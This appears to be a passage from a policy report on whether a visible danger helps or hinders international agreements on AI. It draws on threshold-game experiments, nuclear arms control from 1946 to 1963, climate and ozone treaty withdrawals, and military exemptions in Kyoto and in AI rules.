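Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable. Regulators use the training thresholds in rules such as South Korea's to decide which models to examine, but those thresholds don't mark that level. An incident could prove that the danger is real without showing where the level is.

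Hurlstone and colleagues ran an experiment close to this situation, in which 240 people recruited at the University of Western Australia played a game like Milinski's over ten rounds in groups of six. Groups that fell short of a threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Playing repeated rounds thus seems to have reduced the effect of uncertainty without removing it.

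Some of the groups received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, and the chance of success was 38 per cent. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, players paid significantly more and the chance of success was 61 per cent. With only ten groups of each kind, however, the improvement in success was not statistically significant. Even with the narrower range, only two groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 per player instead of $20.

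### What student groups cannot show about states

The players in these games shared a danger but were not rivals. Nobody gained when another player lost money, and nobody could turn the disaster into a weapon. The experiments therefore measure the fear effect without the prize effect, so the success of the Magdeburg groups is weak evidence of how two armed rivals would behave.

The players also had no way to protect only themselves, whereas a government that doubts a joint effort can spend the money on its own defences instead. Players learned exactly what the others had contributed, but a state may never find out what its rival is training in a data centre. Each player risked only a few tens of euros and answered to no one, while a government has to satisfy ministries, companies and voters who may disagree about the danger.

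Some of the differences favour states. Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for years, write penalties into a treaty and link it to trade. In each of the two Magdeburg groups that failed when the threshold was known, one player contributed far less than pledged, and the others had no way to respond. History is a better guide to how states behave when a danger is also a source of power, and the clearest cases involve nuclear weapons.

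### The Baruch Plan

Few dangers have been as plain as the atomic bomb was after August 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread belief in the following months that any future major war would be atomic, destroying whole cities and killing millions. It also records the prize effect, with the Soviet Union accelerating its bomb project after Hiroshima and Britain restarting its own.

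Fear did make people take radical ideas seriously. In March 1946 a committee under the American official Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal published a plan drafted largely by scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's fissionable material and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Its plants would be spread among countries so that no state would gain too much if the system broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

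The financier Bernard Baruch took a harder version to the United Nations that June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch's plan removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets first, while the United States kept its bombs and could abandon the process with little to lose.

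Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal, under which the United States would have had to disarm first. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the UN commission supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

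By then neither side was negotiating in earnest. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American government had given up hope by the middle of the year, and that both governments kept talking for propaganda. They think the plan faced more than enough obstacles to defeat it, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This new demonstration of the danger again led to a bigger weapon, as the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

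James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, at first took a hawkish line on the bomb. He accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945, after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. The bomb was no less frightening by then, so his shift suggests how much the expected advantage had mattered to him.

In this episode, two governments declined to give up a weapon that one had and the other was about to get. This supports the sceptics' view of what a visible danger can do, but neither government defected, because they had no agreement to break.

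### The agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. Messages between their leaders took hours to transmit, translate and decode. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground.

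The Cuban missile crisis probably helped bring about the 1963 partial test ban treaty, since the Soviet Union had rejected a similar proposal from the United States and Britain in August 1962, before the crisis. But by 1963 the Soviet Union had also finished a long series of tests and was falling out with China, which gave it other reasons to change its mind. Public alarm about radioactive fallout, growing since the 1950s, would have made the treaty attractive even without the crisis.

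The powers had already stopped testing without a treaty in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin. This fits the sceptics' prediction better than anything in the Baruch negotiations does, although the pause was informal and the United States had already declared itself free to resume. The treaty has been much more durable.

The prize effect persisted after the Cuban missile crisis. Both powers kept testing underground, and the Soviet Union built missiles until it roughly matched the United States around the end of the decade. They cooperated on the risk of accidental war and on fallout while competing over the weapons themselves.

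### What differed between 1946 and 1963

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any order of steps in an agreement favoured one side. By 1963 the Soviet Union also had a large arsenal. The United States still had several times as many warheads, but each country could do terrible damage to the other, and neither had to worry that an agreement would leave it without a deterrent.

The treaty was also easier to verify than the Baruch Plan, which would have needed inspectors in mines and factories across the Soviet Union. It covered only tests that outsiders could detect. A test in the atmosphere, for example, releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the site.

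The hotline and the test ban also required much smaller concessions than the plans of 1946, which required states to give up atomic weapons. The hotline required none, and the test ban let states continue to develop weapons through underground tests.

These two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The 1963 negotiations offer a closer comparison, because the same governments, with the same arsenals and recent fright, also discussed a ban on all tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They left underground tests out of the treaty. Rough parity and fear were therefore not enough when verification became intrusive, although a full ban would also have required both sides to give up more.

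AI looks more like the bomb of 1946 in these respects. Its military uses are hard to verify, and the leading states may believe they can still gain a decisive advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that further nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and they see no obvious plateau like this for AI. They also warn against relying too heavily on the Baruch negotiations, which are a single episode and much better documented on the American side.

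### Must a crisis come first?

Wilkinson and colleagues believe that rapid progress on global AI governance may have to wait for a crisis. From their study of past crises, they conclude that economic and infrastructure crises that harm every major power in the same way offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how it was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

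A military AI crisis may not be like that. It could harm one power and impress another, and the two governments might blame each other. One possible crisis the study describes is an autonomous weapon crossing a "red line". A state harmed by such a weapon may try to acquire its own before it seeks a treaty.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017, another of the study's cases, is closer to military AI than banking is. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It spread using a hacking tool that most experts trace to the US National Security Agency, which had lost control of it. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms about unacceptable conduct by states. Those results are useful, but stronger national authorities are a form of self-protection,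 and intelligence services kept collecting similar tools.

The argument also contains a tension, because Wilkinson and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence as both a prize that rivals could not match and an existential risk for whichever state loses the race. If governments see the risk that way, an incident that makes AI look more powerful could strengthen the competition that now blocks agreement. The Soviet response to Hiroshima and the American response to the Soviet nuclear test both followed this pattern.

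Even after a catastrophe, states do not always restrain themselves quickly. Leicht notes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War. The great naval powers stopped it in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. On this account, the declining value of winning the race mattered more than the memory of the war.

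Others doubt that governments need to wait. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) cites the precedent of climate diplomacy. Governments held a first environmental conference in 1972 and started regular climate negotiations in 1995, while Perlo dates the firm scientific consensus on human responsibility to about 2001. So governments can start talks before there is alarm. But Perlo also says that the climate talks took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, whose central emissions commitments are not binding.

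The two camps give similar practical advice. Perlo wants negotiators to draft texts before the risks become concrete. Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty frameworks that states could adopt at short notice, agreed red lines and private diplomatic channels, because the chance a crisis creates soon passes as attention moves elsewhere. The test ban is a good precedent, since negotiators had a modest draft ready before the missiles reached public notice. A comparable step for AI would be a duty to warn other governments about a runaway system, which rivals could accept after a scare without giving up any weapon.

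## Why did great powers leave climate treaties but not the ozone treaty?

The United States is the only great power to have left a climate treaty, though the sceptics' main precedent is the departure of great powers, in the plural, from climate agreements. It has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice, and in February 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the UN climate convention too. Canada, which is not a great power, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. No state has left the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

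Cost and domestic politics explain the withdrawals from climate treaties better than military rivalry does. Members have stayed in the ozone treaty largely because they would gain little by leaving.

### The exits and the reasons given for them

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, sets a general goal and requires members to report their emissions but not to cut them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for developed countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member sets its own target.

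| Country and treaty | Type of step | Notice given | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Kyoto | Abstention (signed 1998, never ratified) | None needed | Never bound |
| Canada, Kyoto | Withdrawal | 15 December 2011 | 15 December 2012 |
| United States, Paris | Withdrawal | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| United States, Paris again | Withdrawal | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
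| United States, climate convention | Withdrawal | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, though people often count Kyoto among the American exits. In July 1997, over four months before the Kyoto conference, the U.S. Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), which opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, and the Clinton administration signed Kyoto the next year but never asked the Senate to approve it.

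President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In a letter to four senators, published by the White House as *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he raised much the same objections, saying that Kyoto exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. That June, in *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (2001), Bush predicted layoffs and higher prices if the country complied.

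Canada did break a commitment. It ratified Kyoto in 2002, and the Canadian audit report *Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* gives its target as average emissions 6 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave. In his statement, printed by Maclean's as *Canada out of Kyoto*, he said that meeting the target would mean taking every vehicle off the roads, or closing the whole farm sector and cutting the heating to every building. The alternative, he said, was to pay other countries C$14 billion, or about C$1,600 per Canadian family. He added that global emissions would rise anyway, because Kyoto did not bind the United States or China.

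The United Nations' official notice, *Canada* (2011), records that Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the target period ended. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada left before anyone could apply that rule. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) noted that Japan and Russia had also said they would accept no new Kyoto targets. Both countries, however, stayed in the treaty.

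The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, and President Trump announced in June 2017 that it would leave. Trump said the agreement worked "to the exclusive benefit of other countries" and offered to negotiate better terms. In a press release that day, *President Trump Puts American Jobs First* (2017), the White House objected to agreements in which America pays and other countries "get the benefit and pay nothing". A country cannot give notice of withdrawal from Paris in its first three years as a member, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a member again on 19 February 2021.

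Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2025), set the exit for 27 January 2026. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reported that Trump had by then called the agreement a "rip off".

The most far-reaching step is the one against the convention itself, which no country had left before. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international bodies, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The bodies include the convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the 66 bodies wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty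 and prosperity, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

The United States is still legally a party to the convention because the withdrawal notice it gave on 27 February 2026 takes effect a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). But it stopped cooperating well before it gave notice. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that in 2025 the government sent no delegation to the convention's meetings and broke a treaty obligation by failing to report its emissions. It also stopped contributing to the core budget, of which it normally pays about 22 per cent.

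A later president could reverse all this. Rejoining the convention would take 90 days and rejoining Paris another 30, although lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote again. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, American lawmakers, governors and former officials were already promising a return, encouraged by the Democrats' victories in that month's congressional elections (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

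### Was military rivalry the cause?

These governments feared that competitors would gain an economic advantage, and none of them said it was leaving because of a military threat. The Byrd-Hagel resolution warned of job losses and "trade disadvantages", and its examples of countries that would escape limits were China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. The United States had a defence treaty with South Korea and no military quarrel with Mexico or Brazil. The senators worried that factories would move abroad, so an ally with lower energy costs was as much of a problem as a rival. Canada's complaint was partly about the United States, its closest ally.

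Military rivalry was also present when the United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, on the same day as China, its main military competitor. Kyoto's limits posed little threat to American military operations, because negotiators had already exempted some of the fuel that armed forces burn.

Of the withdrawals, those of 2026 come closest to having a security motive. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists security, prosperity and sovereignty among the interests that the 66 bodies work against. But the same wording covers the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN Population Fund, so it is weak evidence of why the US left the climate convention. John Kerry, a former Secretary of State and climate envoy, called the exit "a gift to China" (quoted in Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, *Trump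 moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, 2026). If he was right, a government that cared mainly about its rivalry with China should have stayed.

Official statements are imperfect evidence of motive. A government may worry about China's growth partly because a richer China can buy more weapons, and it may not say so. Still, no climate treaty has required a state to give up a weapon, so this effect of rivalry would be indirect. It would be much weaker than the effect sceptics expect with AI, where an agreement would restrain a technology that is itself a source of military power.

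Domestic politics has had a clearer effect. Republican presidents took every American step away from Kyoto, Paris and the convention, while Democratic presidents signed Kyoto, joined Paris and later rejoined it. But a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, championed the convention in 1992, and senators of both parties united behind the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Kyoto therefore had poor prospects in Washington whichever party held the presidency, whereas American membership of Paris has changed each time the presidency changed party.

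### Did states leave as the science became firmer?

In their third and fourth steps, the sceptics predict that states will defect as a danger becomes plain. The scientific case on climate became much firmer over these years. In 1995 the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases from human activity had likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised "likely" to "very likely". In 2013 it said humans were "extremely likely" to be the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

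The American steps also became more drastic, from refusing Kyoto to leaving Paris and then the convention, as the climate scientist Johan Rockström observed in January 2026. He told AP that the world had reached its last chance to cut emissions in time, and that the biggest player was leaving "exactly at that moment".

The dates match, but the science probably did not cause the exits. Every government received the same reports, and almost all of them stayed. In November 2026 André Corrêa do Lago, the diplomat who had presided over the previous year's UN climate conference, said that no other country had left Paris or asked to leave the convention (Meia Hora, *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*, 2026). The winter of 2020–21 is an even better test. The United States left Paris on 4 November and applied to rejoin 77 days later under a new president, although the science had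 not changed.

The governments that left also did not act as if they were frightened. Stronger evidence does not always make a danger feel more pressing. In 2001 Bush accepted that the planet was warming and that human activity had done much to raise greenhouse gas concentrations, but he stressed that nobody could say what level of warming was dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, such uncertainty about the threshold was enough to ruin cooperation. Trump went much further, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

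The American exits are therefore not evidence of how a government acts when it believes in a danger and fears it. Canada is a slightly better case for the sceptics, since Kent said he wanted a binding agreement covering all the major emitters. His government left when it was about to have to pay, which supports the more modest claim that states defect when keeping a promise becomes expensive. The American record also indicates that an election can undo a commitment even when neither the danger nor the cost has changed.

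### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

The complaint that other countries benefit and pay nothing is about free riding. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties could survive this problem. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

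Suppose there are ten identical states. Cutting emissions costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. A state that cuts alone loses 6, so no state will do it. If all ten cut, each receives 40 at a cost of 10, a net gain of 30.

Now suppose that some of the states sign a treaty, and that the members do whatever is best for them as a group. If only two states joined, they would not cut, because each would lose 10 and gain 8. If three joined, they would cut, because each would lose 10 and gain 12. The seven outsiders would then gain 12 each without cutting.

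| Members | A member that stays gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 |

Only a treaty with three members is stable. If one of the three leaves, the other two no longer find it worthwhile to cut, and the state that left loses its net gain of 2. If one of four leaves, the other three keep cutting. The state that left loses the 4 it gained from its own cut but saves 10, so it is better off by 6. Each member of a ten-state treaty has the same incentive to leave. The theory predicts that free riding is strongest where cooperation would achieve most. Full cooperation would be worth 300 to the ten states together, but the stable treaty yields only 90, of which 84 goes to the outsiders.

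With only two states in the world, the result can be much better. Let each cut cost 10 as before and give each state a benefit of 6. If both cut, each receives 12 and gains 2 after costs. If one leaves, the other's cut would cost it 10 and bring it only 6, so it stops cutting too and both get nothing. Both therefore stay. The higher benefit alone does not explain this, because in a world of ten states with the same numbers, the stable treaty would also have two members and the other eight would free ride. Two states can cooperate fully because there is no third state to free ride and because each knows that its own exit would end the deal.

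These results rest on the assumptions that all the states are alike, know the costs and benefits, and can see who is cutting. They also rest on the assumptions that each additional cut is worth as much as the last, that the remaining members reconsider when one leaves, and that there is only one treaty, with no penalties, payments or trade measures. The last assumption is that each state looks only one step ahead. If a member of the treaty of ten expected others to follow it out until only three were left, it would compare the 30 it has now with the 12 it could hope for in the end, and might stay. States that deal with each other year after year can also punish a defector later, which can hold a larger group together.

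The theory fits Kyoto fairly well. Binding targets were expensive, the biggest emitters stayed outside, and Canada left when it could save a large sum without ending the treaty. Paris avoided the problem by asking for less. Members must submit targets but are not legally bound to meet them, so a state can free ride by making a weak pledge, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out. These weaker obligations help explain why nearly every country joined, but not why the United States left, because a government that disliked Biden's target could have set a lower one. Barrett's theory treats each state as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits, but leaving Paris was also a message to voters.

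### Why states stayed in the ozone treaty

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would destroy the layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

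Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs had caused the Antarctic losses. The proof came within months, and governments responded by strengthening the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. The sceptics' prediction fails in this case, because the great powers promised more as the danger became clearer. The Soviet Union joined in 1988, during the Cold War.

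The ozone treaty's costs and benefits were very different from those of climate treaties. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would exceed $1 trillion even if the country acted alone. In the ten-state example, this is equivalent to lowering the cost of a cut from 10 to well below 4, so that a state gains by cutting alone. Substitutes for CFCs made the low cost possible. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell the replacements. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase out its CFC production.

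Poorer countries had less to gain from the ozone treaty. They expected their use of refrigerators to grow quickly, and rich countries had caused most of the damage. Members therefore gave them an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 they also created a fund to pay for the change, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the ten-state example, a reluctant state loses 6 by cutting, but its cut is worth 36 to the other nine, so they could pay it 7 and still be 29 better off between them. The arrangement also avoided the objection that turned the Senate against Kyoto, because developing countries accepted the same duties on a later schedule.

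Trade limits gave states another reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and they later stopped importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose that each outsider in the ten-state example saves 6 by not cutting but loses 1 in trade for every member. An outsider stays out when the treaty has three members, because it loses only 3, but joins when there are seven, because it would otherwise lose 7. Once all ten have joined, leaving would lose a state 9 in trade, so none leaves. The trade limits turn the problem into an assurance game, in which each state is better off joining if enough others do. The negotiators had allowed for this by delaying the treaty's start until its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

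Such limits are harder to use in a climate treaty. Only a few products contained CFCs, but making almost anything produces carbon dioxide, so a similar ban would stop most trade and hurt members as much as outsiders. A powerful outsider can also use trade against a treaty. Carbon Brief reports that in 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions, and governments postponed the plan.

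Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, though some have not always complied. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. Other members paid to close its factories and restricted its exports, and production ended a few years later. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The United States obtained exemptions that let its farmers keep using the pesticide methyl bromide for years after the deadline. In each case members corrected the problem or allowed an exception, and the state remained in the treaty.

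The two treaties differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot establish which feature mattered most, though the order of events helps somewhat. The United States had reason to act before the trade limits or the fund existed, so low costs and large benefits at home probably explain its leadership. China and India joined only after the trade limits and the fund were both in place.

A later amendment to the ozone treaty is a closer comparison, because it concerns warming. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. American manufacturers had substitutes ready and supported the change, and China and India accepted limits too. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. In 1997 the Senate had unanimously opposed a climate treaty that would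 have cost far more and left China free to emit. The memorandum of January 2026, which followed a review of every treaty to which the United States belonged, orders the country out of the climate convention. It does not mention the ozone treaty, although the president was still considering the review's other findings.

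## What happens when armed forces are exempt from the rules?

Negotiators sometimes try to keep a military power inside an agreement by exempting its armed forces from the rules. The United States asked for such an exemption at Kyoto and got part of what it wanted. Several AI agreements have since gone further and excluded military AI altogether. The Kyoto exemption did little harm to the climate because armed forces emit a small share of greenhouse gases, but exempting them from AI rules could do much more harm.

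### What the Pentagon wanted at Kyoto

On 30 September 1997, about two months before the Kyoto conference, the US Department of Defense (1997) told the State Department that it supported a climate agreement, but that the agreement "must protect national security". The Pentagon wanted protection for the ships, aircraft and weapons it used in operations and training, but not for its buildings or ordinary vehicles. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified records, concludes that the United States pushed for an exemption because the Pentagon insisted on it, despite the State Department's concerns.

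At the end of October, American negotiators gave the Russian delegation a *Statement of the United States of America* (1997) asking for help in finding "some kind of national security or national emergency provision". Washington was still divided. According to an internal memo of 23 November, *Climate Treaty* (1997), the Pentagon had sought a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, and no other agency or White House office had supported it. State Department staff suggested that the conference pass a separate decision near its end, which would attract less attention than a clause in the protocol. The Pentagon then offered to accept four smaller measures instead.

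| What the Pentagon sought in November 1997 | What it had a year later |
|---|---|
| No limits on fuel for international military transport | Fuel for all international transport, civilian or military, stays out of national totals |
| Emissions from American bases overseas count as American | Countries may divide them by agreement; otherwise the host country counts them |
| No limits on multilateral operations, including all training overseas | Multilateral operations under the UN Charter stay out of national totals |
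| A promise to spare operations and training from any domestic scheme | The promise, though these emissions still count in the American total |

The conference settled the first and third points on 11 December 1997, the day it adopted the protocol. Its decision, in the records of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), restates an existing accounting rule on transport fuel and excludes emissions from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations". Both kinds of emissions were exempt from the targets, but countries still had to report them separately.

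Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the American delegation, claimed before the Senate in February 1998 that the negotiators had achieved everything the armed forces said they needed (*Eizenstat Prepared Testimony on Kyoto Protocol*, 1998). In his view, the decision covered operations that the UN Security Council had authorised, such as the 1991 Gulf War, and also ones that the United States had started with partners without express authorisation, such as the 1983 invasion of Grenada.

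Even on that reading, much military activity remained subject to the limits, including training flights at home and the heating of barracks. Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in Environment, Law, and History's *National security and climate change* (2022), therefore rejects the common story that Kyoto gave armed forces a large exemption. Hermann finds that the exemptions were narrower than the Pentagon or the treaty's critics wanted.

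### The United States stayed out anyway

In *Climate Change/Military*, a March 1998 report to President Clinton on the politics of the exemption, four of his advisers wrote that the Pentagon was "reasonably satisfied" with Kyoto (Steinberg, Stern and colleagues, 1998). Republican critics were not satisfied, and former officials, including Dick Cheney, were paying for advertisements that said the treaty would hurt the armed forces. Inter Press Service quoted a warning that the treaty would "hamstring American military operations around the world".

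The critics had some reason to worry, because operations and training at home still counted towards the national target. Ashbrook Center's *Global Warming vs. US National Security* cites an internal Pentagon memo which found that a 10 per cent cut in fuel would significantly affect the readiness of ground forces, the time ships spent at sea and flying hours. But Kyoto did not require that cut. Steinberg and colleagues put the Defense Department's share of American carbon emissions at 1.4 per cent, and the share from operations and training at 0.8 per cent. A government could leave those activities uncut and reduce emissions elsewhere instead.

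The advisers recommended publicly promising to do so. They expected the main drawback to be "special pleading" from industries wanting the same treatment. By November the promise had become policy, according to an internal brief, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998).

Despite the military exemption, the United States never ratified Kyoto, and Eizenstat's testimony helps explain why the exemption had so little effect. He listed three American aims at Kyoto: realistic targets that protected the armed forces, market mechanisms such as emissions trading, and meaningful participation by developing countries. He claimed success on the first two but admitted that Kyoto did not meet American requirements on the third, which the Senate had insisted on in the Byrd-Hagel resolution.

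The exemption thus resolved the Pentagon's objection but not the Senate's. It may have made it easier for Clinton to sign, since a public quarrel with the armed forces would have given opponents a strong argument. But a concession to a country's armed forces will not bring the country into a treaty if it is staying out for other reasons. An exemption was not always necessary either, since the United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without one like Kyoto's. Paris required much less of its members, though, so the Pentagon had less to fear.

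### What armed forces report under Paris

The Paris Agreement does not mention armed forces. Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015), quoting the news site Defense One, explained shortly after the conference that countries would not have to cut military emissions but would get no automatic exemption for them either. The War Horse, a news site about the American military, also reports that Paris removed the earlier exemption. Each government decides whether its target covers its armed forces.

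The Paris Agreement is weaker than the Kyoto Protocol in one respect. Kyoto's negotiators wanted countries to report exempt emissions separately, but Paris made the reporting of military emissions voluntary, according to *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Parkinson and Cottrell, 2022). Stuart Parkinson directs Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British membership organisation, and Linsey Cottrell works for the Conflict and Environment Observatory, a British charity. They found that most countries, including some with very large forces, do not require their armed forces to publish meaningful figures. Governments that do report often leave gaps or mix military fuel with civilian fuel, and Parkinson and Cottrell could draw hardly any conclusions from the official data.

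In November 2022, Scientists for Global Responsibility (2022) saw no year-on-year improvement in the quality of this reporting. Reporting by the largest military spender has since worsened. In 2025 the United States did not report its national emissions to the UN at all.

### How much do they emit?

With so little official data, researchers have to estimate military emissions. In *Pentagon Fuel Use, Climate Change, and the Costs of War* (2019), the political scientist Neta Crawford did this for the United States using records of military fuel use. She found that the Defense Department is the world's largest institutional consumer of fossil fuels, and that the American armed forces had emitted 1.2 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases since the start of the "war on terror" in 2001.

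Parkinson and Cottrell used Crawford's American data, with similar figures from Britain and Germany, to estimate emissions for the whole world. For each region, their results follow this formula:

footprint = e × p × (1 + r) × s

Here e is the emissions from bases per member of the armed forces, p is the number of people serving, and r is the ratio of emissions from vehicles, ships and aircraft to emissions from bases. Multiplying the first three terms gives operational emissions. The last term, s, scales these up to include the supply chain, such as weapons factories.

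In North America, for example, about 1.45 million people serve in the armed forces. At 13 tonnes per person a year, bases emit about 19 million tonnes. If mobile emissions are 2.6 times as high as base emissions, as in Britain, operational emissions total 68 million tonnes. With Germany's ratio of 0.7, they total 32 million. Multiplying these totals by 5.8 to include supply chains gives a footprint of between 187 and 396 million tonnes.

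| World total | Low estimate | High estimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational emissions | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Full carbon footprint | 3.3% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

The best estimates lie above the middle of each range because Parkinson and Cottrell thought it unrealistic that all the world's forces would use as little fuel per soldier as Germany's. At 5.5 per cent, the world's armed forces would have the fourth-largest footprint if they were a country, ahead of Russia. The figure leaves out fires, destruction and rebuilding caused by war, and the extra warming from aircraft exhaust at high altitude.

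The uncertainty is probably greater than the published range suggests. The figures for bases come from three countries with 9 per cent of the world's military personnel, and the range reflects only the choice between the British and German ratios. The supply-chain multiplier is fixed at 5.8, a figure from a single analysis of British military spending that was raised from 3.6 after a correction for under-reported emissions. Because operational emissions are about 1 per cent of the world total, a multiplier of 2.5, the average for transport companies, would give a total footprint of about 2.5 per cent, and one of 8.7, the average for manufacturers, would give nearly 9. Oliver Heidrich and colleagues gave a wider range of about 1 to 5 per cent in a 2022 comment in *Nature*, summarised in Newcastle University's *Comment* (2022).

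The headline figure also overstates what the Kyoto exemption left out. A factory that makes tanks counts in its country's total like any other factory. Armed forces' operational emissions are about 1 per cent of the world's total, and the exemption covered only some of them.

### The exemptions in AI rules

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company is using them. A system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes is still covered, according to the Act's preamble.

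The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention, while for national security a state "shall not be required to apply" it, so each government can choose whether to do so. The European Commission (2025) adds that national security work must still respect international human rights law and democratic processes.

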